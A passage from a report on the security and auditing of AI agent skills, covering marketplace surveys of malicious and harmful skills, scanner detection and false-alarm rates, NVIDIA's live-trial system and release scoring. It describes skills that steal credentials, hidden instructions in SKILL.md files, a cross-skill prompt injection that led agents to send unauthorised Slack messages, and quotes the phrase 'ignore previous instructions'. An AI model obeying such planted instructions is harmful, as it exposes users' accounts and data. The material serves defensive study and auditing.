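Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out an early large survey of published skills, *Agent Skills in the Wild*. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. After they removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose repositories no longer existed, 31,132 were left. Automated scanners picked out 12,847 of these as candidates, and 8,126 (26.1% of the 31,132) remained after Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed them.

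Nearly half of the flagged skills (12.8% of the sample) had only minor weaknesses, such as installing other software without specifying a version. Another 8.1% of the sample contained patterns that could come from either carelessness or hostile intent, such as sending data to an outside address. The remaining flagged skills (5.2% of the sample) contained patterns that, in the researchers' view, strongly suggest malice or create an immediate risk.

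Two researchers checked the method by labelling 200 skills by hand. Of the skills that the system flagged, 86.7% were vulnerable by their definition, and the system found 82.5% of all the vulnerable ones. This supports the 26.1% figure as a measure of risky patterns, but it is little evidence of intent. When the researchers read the 87 riskiest skills, they found clear signs of malice in only 23. Carelessness could explain the other 64. In a pilot, they also ran 25 skills that the system had flagged with high confidence, and 72% showed exploitable behaviour.

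Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked specifically for attacks. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. Pattern matching and a review by GPT-5.2 flagged 4,287 skills with signs of known attacks.
2. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated environment that contained fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network connections and file access. In 762 cases they saw something suspicious.
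3. Two researchers separately examined all 762, comparing what each skill did with what its description promised. They confirmed 157 as malicious.

The 157 confirmed attacks make up 0.16% of the sample, or one for every 27 flagged skills. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

The true number was probably higher. Each run lasted no more than 60 seconds, and when the researchers rechecked a tenth of the flagged but unconfirmed skills, they judged 1.9% to be missed attacks. If the same proportion held for the rest, there would be about 80 more, raising the rate to 0.24%. Most of the other skills in that tenth contained code that had not run within the 60 seconds, so the trials could not show what it would do.

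In *Agent Skills: A Data-Driven Analysis*, Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026) used the language model Qwen2.5-32B to rate how much harm each of 40,285 skills could do. The skills were listed on skills.sh by 5 February 2026. The model assigned each skill one of four levels based on its SKILL.md file, assuming the worst case. It rated 54% as safe, 5% as a privacy risk, 30% as a moderate risk and 9% as critical.

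"Critical" here covers abilities such as running any command, handling passwords or moving money. A legitimate skill for managing a company's servers could easily be rated critical, and software engineering had the highest share of critical skills, at 14%. A malicious skill could also get a low rating if its SKILL.md file looked harmless and the attack was in a script, since the model did not read the scripts. The ratings can help reviewers decide which skills need the closest review, but they do not estimate how many skills are dangerous to install.

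### Why the rates run from 0.16% to over 30%

In *Red Skills or Blue Skills?*, Hu and Shang (2026) gathered the available safety labels for 26,502 skills on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. Over 30% of these skills were labeled suspicious or malicious. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) covers 3,984 skills from major marketplaces and reports at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of them, as well as 76 confirmed malicious payloads. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of 150,108 skills from seven registries that found 620 malicious ones.

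| Survey | Skills | What the researchers counted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and Shang | 26,502 | Labels of "suspicious" or "malicious" | Over 30% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Risky patterns, including careless ones | 26.1% |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats* | 3,984 | Critical security issues | 13.4% |
| Ling, Zhong and Huang | 40,285 | Critical harm possible in the worst case | 9% |
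| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Signs of known attacks | 4.4% |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats* | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious payloads | About 1.9% |
| Study cited by Zhang and colleagues | 150,108 | Malicious skills | 0.4% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour that two reviewers confirmed | 0.16% |

The reported rates differ mostly because the surveys counted different things. The two surveys led by Liu offer the cleanest comparison, because they used the same two marketplaces about a month apart and share four authors. The December survey flagged 26.1% of skills and the January survey flagged 4.4%. Skills are very unlikely to have become that much safer in a month. The December survey counted poor security habits, whereas the January survey looked mainly for patterns from documented attacks. Its 4.4% fell to 0.16% when only confirmed attacks were counted.

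Some skills are also dangerous by design. A skill that tests a company's defences has to look for passwords and sensitive files, as an attacker would. Liu, Wang and colleagues flagged 67.4% of the security skills in a sample they had sorted by purpose. After reading 60 of those, they estimated the real vulnerability rate at 21.4%.

A still broader measure is whether an attacker could make an agent do something malicious with a skill under any configuration. *Beyond Maliciousness* cites a study by Nöther and colleagues, who searched for such configurations and found at least one for most of 473 popular skills. This shows how much the risk depends on the configuration, but a user with the default settings may never be exposed to the attack.

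The proportion of malicious skills also differs between registries. Using the same method for both, Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed that 0.08% of the skills from skills.rest and 0.19% of those from skillsmp.com were malicious. A single group can also change a registry's rate. One actor was responsible for 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills they found. *MalSkillBench* (2026) reports a similar concentration among 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 607 of which told the user or agent to install a supposedly necessary extra program first. A survey that samples a registry during such a campaign will find far more malicious skills than one that samples it after a cleanup.

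*SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March 2026 statement by Cisco that the ClawHavoc campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry. That implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, but by 18 March researchers could collect 26,629 skills from ClawHub, of which 800 would be 3%. The 20% figure probably describes an earlier and much smaller registry.

The choice of rate makes a large difference to a company. If its employees installed 200 skills at random and 0.16% of all skills were malicious, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be about 27%. At 1.9%, it would be about 98%. Employees don't choose at random, and popular skills may be safer than average, but a popular skill can still be malicious. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a cloud backup skill with 2,847 downloads that collected API keys and login details and sent them to an outside server.

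### Malicious skills found since the spring

ESET's *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026), published in July, covers almost 900,000 skills from popular repositories. The company expanded its scans quickly between March and May, so its counts and its rates moved in opposite directions:

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skills scanned | 60,000 | Almost 900,000 |
| Suspicious | About 10,000 (17%) | Over 25,000 (3%) |
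| Blocked as malicious | About 600 (1%) | Over 3,000 (0.3%) |

The number of malicious skills ESET found grew fivefold while their share fell by two-thirds. The share may have fallen because ESET extended its scans to collections with fewer malicious skills, so the drop doesn't show that skills became safer.

ESET also uses a broad definition of malice. Its examples include skills for attacking computer networks, which authorised security testers may use legitimately. Another blocked skill used the owner's key for Google's Gemini to analyse videos. ESET was concerned that the author could later change the instructions to send themselves the key. Liu, Chen and colleagues would have counted this skill as malicious only if they had seen it send a key off the machine or do something else hostile.

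The most common harm to users is account theft. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, 107 targeted passwords, keys or other credentials, and 90 sent data to outsiders or contained instructions to do so. One email skill copied every message to an attacker. A calculator skill gave a stranger control of the user's computer. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports similar results for 82 skills that combined a harmless purpose with a hidden attack. Most of them either stole credentials or, in 34 cases, installed malware. Another skill sent users' requests, including details that identified their investment portfolios, through the attacker's servers.

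Many of these problems also occur in other software. *MalSkillBench* describes most of its 703 cases as attacks that criminals had already used against package registries. Skills also allow attacks written in prose. In the sample by Liu, Chen and colleagues, 84.2% of the faults were in SKILL.md files and 8.5% in scripts, so a reviewer who checked only the code would have missed most of them.

Criminals have also used ClawHub skills to make money from agents without stealing passwords. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two new techniques for doing this. ESET considers some skills risky even though they do what they promise, such as one that lets an agent shop with the user's payment details. A harmful update to that skill could redirect the goods to someone else. ESET also found supposed security scanners that detected little beyond obvious threats,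 yet led agents to tell users with confidence that a file was safe. Even if their developers mean well, such scanners could make users less careful.

The malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) wrote in April that attackers were starting to use skills to reach their victims. Registries have begun to respond to malicious skills. ClawHub checks uploads with VirusTotal, warns users about suspicious skills, and blocks downloads of those that the scans flag as malicious. According to Unit 42, OpenClaw is also working with NVIDIA to run NVIDIA's analysis tool on every skill. Removal has sometimes been slow. When *Exploring the Emerging Threats* came out, at least eight skills that its researchers had confirmed as malicious were still available on ClawHub.

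### Skills that work as intended for a harmful purpose

A malware scan would not flag the skill that forges receipts, because it doesn't harm the person who installs it. In *HARMFULSKILLBENCH*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues call such skills "harmful" and use "malicious" for skills that harm the user. They count a skill as harmful if its intended use violates AI companies' usage policies, and they drew up 21 categories from Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies.

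The study covered 98,440 skills that had appeared on ClawHub and skills.rest by 18 March 2026. GPT-5.4-Mini read each skill's name, description and section headings and scored it three times against every category. Of these skills, 4,858 (4.93%) scored above the threshold for being considered harmful. The rate was 8.84% on ClawHub and 3.49% on skills.rest. The most frequent categories were cyber attacks, invasion of privacy, fraud, unsupervised financial advice and abuse of online platforms.

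About a third of the 4,858 skills give professional advice, such as medical or legal advice, without telling the agent to involve a human expert or disclose that the advice comes from AI. One of these calculates the risk of death for patients in intensive care. It is well written and based on published medical methods, and its author could make it comply with the policies by adding a few sentences. The remaining 3,175 skills, or 3.2% of the sample, fall into categories that the policies forbid outright.

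Even the 4.9% rate is probably too high. Two people reviewed 500 of the higher-scoring skills and agreed with the model on 74% of those above the threshold. If that held for everything the model flagged, the overall rate would be about 3.6%. The reviewers didn't check skills with low scores, so how many the model missed is unknown.

People install harmful skills. On ClawHub, the median harmful skill had 261 downloads, compared with 229 for other skills. The average was lower for harmful skills, however, because the most popular skills on the site were harmless.

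Jiang, Zhang and colleagues then tested whether such skills change what a model agrees to do. They paired each of 200 harmful skills with a harmful request. They took 138 of the skills from the two registries and wrote the other 62 to cover rare categories. They gave the requests to six models, including GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, with and without the matching skill. Another model scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1.

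For the same requests, the average harm score was 0.27 without the skill and 0.47 with it. The average rose to 0.76 when the user made no harmful request and only asked the model to read the skill and plan how to carry out its purpose. The models then refused less than 10% of the time on average. GPT-5.4-Mini refused 33% of the time, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2 never refused.

The comparison between 0.27 and 0.47 is the fairer one because only the skill changed. The models wrote plans without carrying them out, so the experiment measures willingness more than damage. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning as far as they could, and all six models are now well behind the leading ones. Newer models may refuse more, but a developer who measures refusals only with plain requests could overestimate how often the same model will refuse once a user has installed a skill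 like these.

Benign skills can also make agents act less safely. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (November 2026) compares agents with and without ordinary skills, using five models and three benchmarks. Skills written by experts raised success on legitimate tasks by 8.7 percentage points, but they also raised the rate of unsafe actions on harmful requests by 12.7 points. Skills drawn from the recorded work of other agents showed the same pattern.

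A likely reason is that good instructions make an agent more capable, whatever the user wants from it. A skill that explains how to message a long list of customers could help with fraud as well as a newsletter. An auditor could read every line of that skill and find none of the four faults. To detect the effect, they would need paired trials with requests an agent should refuse.

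## What document review, scanning and live trials can each detect

An auditor can check a skill against format rules, ask a language model to grade its text, scan its files for security risks, or watch an agent use it in a live trial. The table lists these methods from cheapest to most expensive.

| Method | What the auditor supplies | What comes out | Example of a fault it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
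| Format rules | The skill's files | A score and a list of broken rules | Tidy instructions that make no sense |
| Grading by a language model | SKILL.md, sometimes with the scripts | Scores for qualities such as clarity, with reasons | A clear skill that the agent never opens |
| Security scanning | Some or all of the skill's files | Suspected risks, usually with a severity | A wrong hotel limit |
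| Live trials | The skill, test tasks and at least one configuration | Recorded runs, scored with and without the skill | A fault in a part that no test task uses |

In August 2026, NVIDIA researchers applied three of these methods to the same skills and compared the results. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* describes their system, ACES (Agentic Continuous Evaluation of Skills). They started with 145 skills, some from internal company repositories and some from public catalogues.

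### Format rules

A program can check a skill's format in milliseconds without a language model. ACES has about 50 rules, which check, for example, whether the skill's name matches its folder, whether the scripts are present, and whether the description says when to use the skill. The rules are grouped into correctness, discoverability, reliability and efficiency. Each group starts with 100 points and loses some for every broken rule. The overall score is a weighted average in which correctness counts most, and the pass mark is 70.

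Of the 145 skills, 94.5% passed, but only 48.9% reached 80 points. Almost none listed the tools they needed, and 97.9% had no section on their limitations. A skill can meet the public specification and still break many of NVIDIA's rules.

Format rules are good at finding missing parts. A rule that checks for scripts could have caught the medical skill whose scripts folder was empty. But the rules cannot judge meaning. The instruction "handle errors appropriately" satisfies a rule that checks for words about error handling, although it doesn't tell the agent what to do. The expense skill would get the same score whether its hotel limit was 150 euros or 15,000.

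### Grading by a language model

A language model can recognise that an instruction such as "handle errors appropriately" is too vague. In ACES, a model reads SKILL.md and sometimes the scripts, then scores the skill from 0 to 10 on each of nine criteria, including whether an agent could follow the instructions without further explanation and whether a realistic user request would match the description. A tenth criterion applies when the model also receives supporting files.

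Of the 145 skills, 86.2% passed this test, but the scores depended on which model graded them. NVIDIA's researchers tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small in-house model, and the strictest and most lenient differed by about 1.5 points out of 10. The three models ranked the skills in a similar order, so an auditor can compare skills graded by the same model but should reset the pass mark after switching graders.

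The model's scores were only weakly correlated with the format scores (Spearman correlation 0.14, where 1 means the rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated), even though the model had seen the format results before grading, which might have brought its scores closer to them. Some skills had the right fields but vague instructions, and others had good instructions but missing fields. The format scores were also bunched together, so small differences could change a skill's rank and weaken the correlation.

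Neither score predicted how much a skill helped in live trials. Across the 62 skills with complete data, the correlation with the live gain was −0.02 for the format score and −0.03 for the model's grade. With so few skills, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.27 to 0.23, so a weak relationship is still possible. Most of the skills had passed both tests, so these results are weak evidence about very badly written ones. But a company could not use either score to pick the most useful skills from a reasonably well-written collection.

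A model that grades the expense skill can detect when SKILL.md and the travel policy file give different hotel limits. If both files give the same wrong limit, the model needs the company's real policy to find the error.

### Security scanning

Security scanners look for signs that a skill could cause harm. Some match patterns in the text and code, such as commands that delete files. Others use a language model to assess what the instructions would lead an agent to do. Antivirus services compare files with known malware and check the reputation of web addresses. Many scanners combine these techniques.

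NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* is an open-source scanner that accepts a code repository, a web address, a zip file, a folder or a single file. It combines pattern checks with an optional language-model review and returns a risk score and a recommendation on whether to install the skill.

SkillSpector is also part of SkillEvaluator, NVIDIA's open-source software for auditing skills. According to NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, SkillEvaluator first checks the format and runs the security scan, then looks for similar skills in the catalogue, then runs live trials. The security scan skips the skill's evaluation files, so a reviewer has to check them separately if they are in the published folder.

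Most scanners examine one skill at a time, so they miss risks that arise between skills. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that also traces how one skill's output can reach another. In a test on 1,325 sets of skills, it flagged 665 of the 668 risky sets and only 9 of the other 657.

The same scanner found two such risks among 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories. One risk involved two skills used together, one that searches past conversations and one that posts to Slack, a workplace chat service. An instruction hidden in an old conversation could make an agent send an unauthorised message. In the researchers' tests, GPT-5.2-Codex followed the hidden instruction in two of 12 runs and GLM-5 in seven of 12.

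### How many harmful skills scanners find

Before relying on SkillAudit's scanner, *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* tested it on 29 skills in which experts had planted 186 flaws. The scanner found 169 of them, or 90.9%. It also reported 50 flaws that were not there, so 77.2% of its reports were correct.

The scanner found 97.0% of the high-severity flaws and 81.4% of the low-severity ones. This was a favourable test, because experts chose and planted the flaws. The scanner may do worse on accidental flaws or on types of attack the experts did not think of.

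Scanners vary widely in how many malicious skills they detect. *AgentTrap* (2026) compared several on the same 91 malicious and 50 harmless skills. Cisco's pattern-matching scanner flagged 26 of the malicious skills and five of the harmless ones. A scanner that combined pattern matching with a language model flagged 44 malicious skills and three harmless ones. AgentTrap's own language-model reviewer did best, flagging 80 malicious skills and two harmless ones, but the test skills came from the same project.

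VirusTotal flagged none of the 141 skills. The malicious ones were test cases, so antivirus companies had probably never seen them, and some of the attacks were written in ordinary language. A clean VirusTotal result is therefore weak evidence that a new skill is safe.

An attacker who knows how a scanner works can also deceive it.

### False alarms on legitimate skills

A scanner that flags every skill will catch all the harmful ones, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of legitimate skills flagged. Several studies measured both on SkillTrustBench, a collection of 5,520 real skills labelled as malicious, suspicious or normal. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which introduced the collection, tested one scanner with different language models and found that its false-alarm rate varied considerably depending on the model.

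*SkillSentry* (2026) reports that Cisco's scanner, used with a language model, found 97.0% of the harmful skills in SkillTrustBench but also flagged more than half of the legitimate ones. The SkillSentry tool, which checks what a skill does when it runs, found almost as many harmful skills with far fewer false alarms. Gandhi and colleagues compared their scanner with others, including SkillSieve, on a 556-skill subset of the benchmark.

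| Scanner | Harmful skills found | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 97.0% | 53.7% |
| SkillSentry | 96.1% | 4.2% |
| The scanner by Gandhi and colleagues | 95.9% | 4.2% |
| SkillSieve | 55.4% | 0.6% |

SkillSieve rarely flagged legitimate skills but missed nearly half of the harmful ones. To save money, it applies simple filters first and sends only some skills to a language model. Gandhi and colleagues found that these filters caused almost all of the misses by passing harmful skills as safe, so the language model never checked them.

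Simpler tools also do badly on legitimate files. In *SkillGate* (2026), the scanner ClawVet flagged 756 of 1,500 harmless skill files, and SkillScanner flagged 261 at its best setting. The tool in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, but its developers generated those skills for the test and acknowledge that real skills, which often run programs and connect to the internet, would be harder.

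Scanners can wrongly flag even official skills. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) describes running SkillSpector, using only its pattern checks, on the skills installed at a small firm. SkillSpector marked 15 skills "do not install", and almost all of them were official plugins from the companies whose tools the firm used.

One plugin warned the agent that a folder might be named "ignore previous instructions" and told it to treat such a name as plain text. SkillSpector matched the quoted phrase and reported the warning as a prompt injection attack. Churchill recommends scanning every new skill but reading each finding before acting on it.

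A second check can remove many false alarms. After the first scan, Gandhi and colleagues give a language model the relevant lines of the skill and ask about each suspected flaw:

- Does the skill really do this, or does it only mention it in an example or a warning?
- Can content from outside, such as a web page, control what happens?
- Would the result go beyond what the user authorised?

The scanner reports the flaw only if the model answers yes to all of these and quotes evidence from the files. In tests, this step cut the false-alarm rate from 33.5% to 4.6%. The scanner checked the 1,587 public skills one at a time and reported 59 flaws, and three outside analysts confirmed 53. The analysts themselves also searched 52 of the skills and found nine flaws, eight of which the scanner had reported.

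Even a false-alarm rate of 4.2% can create a lot of review work, because malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 0.16% of them are malicious, the rate that reviewers confirmed in the January survey of two marketplaces. A scanner that finds 95.9% of harmful skills would catch 153 of the 160 malicious ones. With a false-alarm rate of 4.2%, it would also flag about 4,200 others, so about one flagged skill in 28 would be malicious. Some of the rest might have flaws worth fixing, but a registry that blocked every flagged skill would mostly block skills from legitimate authors.

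### Why scanners disagree

Scanners can disagree widely about which skills to flag. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared the results of VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a pattern-matching scanner for 67,453 ClawHub skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, but all three flagged only 468. For 81.9% of the flagged skills, the warning came from a single scanner.

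Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, attribute the difference between the scanners' results to what each one examines. VirusTotal checks the files for known malware, while SkillSpector checks a skill's instructions and the access it requests. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills that ClawHub had judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of those judged only suspicious. These figures don't independently measure accuracy, because ClawHub's verdicts came from a language model that was given the scanners' results.

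SkillSpector can flag a skill that has nothing wrong with it. It also flagged 32.7% of the skills that ClawHub judged clean. One of them copies a user's meeting notes to local files and openly uses the user's existing login to do so. Its risk score of 100 is useful to someone deciding whether to grant that access but does not measure the author's honesty.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two people with experience in software security labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged a skill if it had a definite problem that deserved human review, even if the skill was not malicious.

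| Scanner | Flags that the reviewers agreed with | Skills needing review that it found | Other skills it flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 67% | 61% | 19% |
| Pattern matching | 75% | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% | 15% |

No scanner was best on every measure. Among skills that none of the three scanners flagged, an estimated 24% still needed review, which is a reason not to treat three clean results as proof of safety. The estimate comes from a set of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to archived copies, so it may not hold for the whole registry.

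Scanners sometimes seem to disagree because they label the same problem differently. One of the 317 malicious skills studied in *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contained a command that downloads a program and runs it. Cisco's scanner labeled the command a supply chain attack, and another scanner, Caterpillar, labeled it data theft. An auditor who counted warnings would count this problem twice.

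Gao and colleagues sorted the scanners' warnings into shared categories by how each attack works. Even then, 82.4% of the risks reported in the malicious skills were flagged by only one scanner. In a separate comparison of four scanners on 386 marketplace skills, the figure was 79.9%. Two of those four scanners together reported 91.5% of the risks that all four found, so the other two added little. The study did not check how many of the reported risks were real.

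Requiring a skill to pass every check can make false alarms much more common. If four independent checks each wrongly flagged 20% of sound skills, 59% of sound skills would fail at least one. In *SkillProbe*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a strict rule of this kind for the first stage of an audit of 2,500 ClawHub skills. More than 90% of the popular skills failed the audit. That could mean that popular skills are dangerous, that the audit is too strict, or both.

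### Live trials in ACES

In a live trial, an agent has to find the skill, understand it and use it. ACES runs these trials in pairs. Authors can write the test cases themselves or have a language model draft them from SKILL.md. The drafts cover four kinds of request, shown here for the expense skill:

- **The request names the skill:** "Use monthly-expense-report for October."
- **The request implies it:** "Can you do my October expenses?"
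- **The request adds context:** "I'm back from Lyon and finance closes the books on Friday. Can you sort out my October claim?"
- **The request should not trigger the skill:** "Forecast our sales for October."

Auditors can keep other skills installed in both runs and remove only the skill under test from the comparison run. The agent then has to choose between skills, as it would on an employee's computer. The author also lists what the agent should do, in sentences such as "The agent read the travel policy before marking the hotel bill." A language model then checks whether each sentence is true against the record of the run.

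ACES scores every run on six measures, each from 0 to 1. Skill Lift is the average score with the skill minus the average score without it. The table gives the average gain on each measure. The security figure is calculated from the other five and the overall result.

| Measure | What it checks | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill execution | Whether the agent opened the skill, ran the right script and followed the right order | 0.326 |
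| Behaviour check | How many of the author's expected actions the agent took | 0.298 |
| Skill efficiency | Whether the agent avoided irrelevant skills and wasted steps | 0.276 |
| Goal accuracy | Whether the agent achieved the user's goal | 0.217 |
| Accuracy | Whether the answer was correct and useful | 0.143 |
| Security | Whether the agent avoided leaking secrets, destructive commands and unauthorised access | 0.02 |

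The results cover 947 pairs of runs across 58 skills and four harnesses. The average score rose from 0.533 without the skill to 0.746 with it, a Skill Lift of 0.213. The score rose in 689 pairs, stayed the same in 171 and fell in 87.

This figure exaggerates how much the skills helped users, because some of the measures give points for using the skill. An agent without the skill has no SKILL.md file to open, so it loses points for skill execution even if it completes the task perfectly. It may also fail the behaviour check for not following steps it has never seen. The fairer figure is the average gain on accuracy and goal accuracy alone, which was 0.180.

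Even that figure may be slightly too high, because one of the five yes-or-no questions behind the accuracy score is whether the agent identified the correct skill. Goal accuracy doesn't include that question and still rose by 0.217, so the skills probably did help.

It is less certain how far the result applies to other companies' skills, because NVIDIA was partly testing its own and skill authors had a say in the test cases. NVIDIA has not released the full records because they contain internal details. The gain also varied widely by harness, from 0.090 in Terminus-2 to 0.361 in OpenCode, though not every skill ran in every harness. Some runs had no score, but Skill Lift was still 0.184 when the researchers counted missing with-skill runs as failures.

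An auditor can use the records of the 87 negative pairs to find out what went wrong. In some cases the agent opened the skill but skipped a check or gave an incomplete answer. One skill for a multi-step company task had passed both document tests but lowered goal accuracy by 0.167 in one harness. The records showed that its instructions did not explain how to wait for a slow operation or when to retry.

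### What live trials miss

A live trial can also miss a fault if the tester checks only the final result. NVIDIA's researchers tested a public skill that prepares records of agent conversations for sharing and is supposed to remove secrets from them. The skill passed all 11 format checks and scored 89 out of 100 for quality. In the trial, its script left a fake access key in an intermediate file. The agent noticed the key and removed it from the final file but left it in the intermediate one.

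Accuracy and goal accuracy were perfect with and without the skill, so neither score revealed the leak. An additional test of the intermediate file found the key. This was a single pair of runs, but it shows why a tester should check every file that a skill creates.

The test cases can also contain the same error as the skill. Suppose a language model writes the expense skill's test cases and takes the hotel limit from the skill's travel policy. If that limit is wrong, the expected answer will be wrong too, and the agent will pass by applying it. ACES can update expected answers from earlier runs, which could preserve such a mistake. Someone who knows the company's rules has to supply the correct limit.

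Language models grade much of each live trial, and NVIDIA's researchers did not measure how often different models agree on the grades or compare the grades with human judgement. An auditor can avoid some of this uncertainty by using a program to check results that have a definite answer, such as the total of an expense report.

### What an audit costs

Scanning is fast enough to repeat whenever a skill changes. For the 1,587 public skills, the pattern and code checks by Gandhi and colleagues took about 16 minutes. A language model then reviewed the instructions in 55 minutes, and the second check, which also used a language model, took up to another hour. Together, these last two steps processed about 6,000 tokens of input per skill. These figures don't include the time people need to read the findings.

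Live trials take much longer. The maximum number of runs is:

2 × skills × harnesses × cases × attempts

A company that tests 50 skills in three harnesses, with four cases per skill and three attempts at each case, needs 2 × 50 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 3,600 runs, because each attempt is a pair of runs. Testing a second model in every harness would double that.

The time per run depends partly on how many other skills are installed. In a separate NVIDIA test, runs took an average of 258 seconds with one skill available, 451 seconds with 20 and 1,290 seconds with 50. At 258 seconds each, 3,600 runs would take 258 hours if done one after another, or about 13 hours if done 20 at a time. With 50 skills available, the same runs would take five times as long.

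Running 3,600 trials would give only 12 pairs for each skill in each harness, based on four tasks. That is enough to reveal a skill that fails often, but usually not enough to confirm a modest gain. Chettupalli and Dingari estimated that testing a typical helpful skill takes about 56 tasks. With one attempt at each, the company would need about 16,800 runs.

NVIDIA's researchers therefore scan skills after every change but save live trials for skills that are about to be released, are high-risk or worry a reviewer. A company can also reduce the number of runs by testing only the harnesses its employees use. With one harness instead of three, the 3,600 runs fall to 1,200, and retesting a single skill after a change takes 24 runs.

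## Turning audit results into a release decision

After an audit, a company has to decide whether to release the skill, restrict it or send it back to its author. The evidence can include scanner findings, several scores and the records of hundreds of runs. The company can combine these results into one score, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. It can also set veto gates, which are tests a skill must pass to be released, whatever its other results.

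### Additive scores

SkillAudit, the system that writes its own tests for each skill, starts every skill at 100 points and subtracts a penalty for each flaw. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* defines the penalty as:

severity × confidence that the flaw exists × confidence that an agent will trigger it

Severity is 15 for a high-severity flaw, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a low one. Both confidences lie between 0 and 1, and the minimum score is 10. A skill that scores 100 is labeled "Pass", one that scores at least 80 is "Caution", and anything lower is "Risky".

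The second confidence depends on what happens in a live trial. The table shows the score of a skill whose only flaw is a high-severity one that the scanner is certain about.

| Result of the live trial | Confidence that an agent will trigger the flaw | Skill's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent completed the risky step | 0.86 to 1.00 | 85 to 87 |
| There was strong but incomplete evidence that it did | 0.51 to 0.85 | 87 to 92 |
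| The agent refused | 0.50 | 92.5 |
| The agent could have taken the step but did not | 0.20 to 0.49 | 93 to 97 |
| The agent hardly approached the step | 0.10 to 0.19 | 97 to 98.5 |
| Nobody ran a trial | 0.60 | 91 |

Every row is labeled "Caution". If the expense skill contained a hidden instruction and the agent carried it out, the skill would still score 85. A well-meant skill with five confirmed low-severity flaws, such as a missing time limit or temporary files it never deletes, would score 75 and be labeled "Risky".

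The total also depends on how the checklist divides up an attack. SkillAudit deducts 15 points for gaining access to passwords and 10 for sending data to an outside address. A script that did both could lower the skill's score to 75, while an equally harmful instruction that matched only the password entry would lower it to 85.

In a SkillAudit run on 226 public skills with GPT-5.4 in Codex, 128 skills passed, 81 (35.8%) were rated "Caution" and 17 (7.5%) were rated "Risky". A user cannot tell from the "Caution" label alone whether the problem is a trivial flaw or a confirmed severe one.

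SkillAudit took its cut-off of 80 from a tool with a different scale. *SkillTester* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) runs three groups of security tests, on abnormal behaviour, permissions and sensitive data, and averages their pass rates. A skill that fails half of the sensitive-data tests and passes all the others scores (100 + 100 + 50) / 3 = 83.3, which is rated "Caution". Wang and colleagues describe their default settings as "a transparent starting point rather than a final calibration".

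SkillTester's separate usefulness score can also hide large differences between skills. A task earns 100 points if the agent succeeds only with the skill, 50 if it succeeds equally efficiently with and without it, and 0 if it fails with the skill. If an agent already completes all ten test tasks and a skill changes nothing, that skill scores 50. Another skill might enable the agent to complete five tasks it would otherwise fail, while the agent still fails the other five. That skill also scores 50, even though it raises the success rate by 50 percentage points.

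Both tools report usefulness and safety separately. This is sensible, because a large gain in usefulness should not make up for a danger.

### Veto gates

A veto gate prevents a skill's strengths from outweighing a serious fault. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes a way to judge whole agents that also keeps a numerical score. It combines the results with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them, so one bad result lowers the score more than it would lower an ordinary average. With equal weights, results of 100 and 25 have a geometric mean of 50, compared with an ordinary average of 62.5. If the agent also has a fault on a list of blocking conditions, its score cannot exceed a cap just below the release threshold. Missing evidence on a required quality has a similar effect until someone supplies it.

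*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a scheme that leaves more room for human judgement, designed for systems that retrieve documents to answer questions. Users assign each measurement one of three roles: observe, review or block. A failure in an "observe" measurement appears in the report but does not affect the decision, while a "review" failure sends the case to a person. Some failures, such as leaked secrets or personal data, block release whatever role the users chose. A case with no results counts as "not evaluable" rather than as a pass.

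As with scanners, each additional gate makes it more likely that a false alarm will block a sound skill. Gates therefore suit serious faults that an auditor can verify.

### How MedSkillAudit reaches a decision

MedSkillAudit, the audit for medical research skills, uses both gates and scores. Hou and colleagues built it from a Python script, which carries out the first checks, and an agent that runs on Claude. In version 1.0, the audit has five steps:

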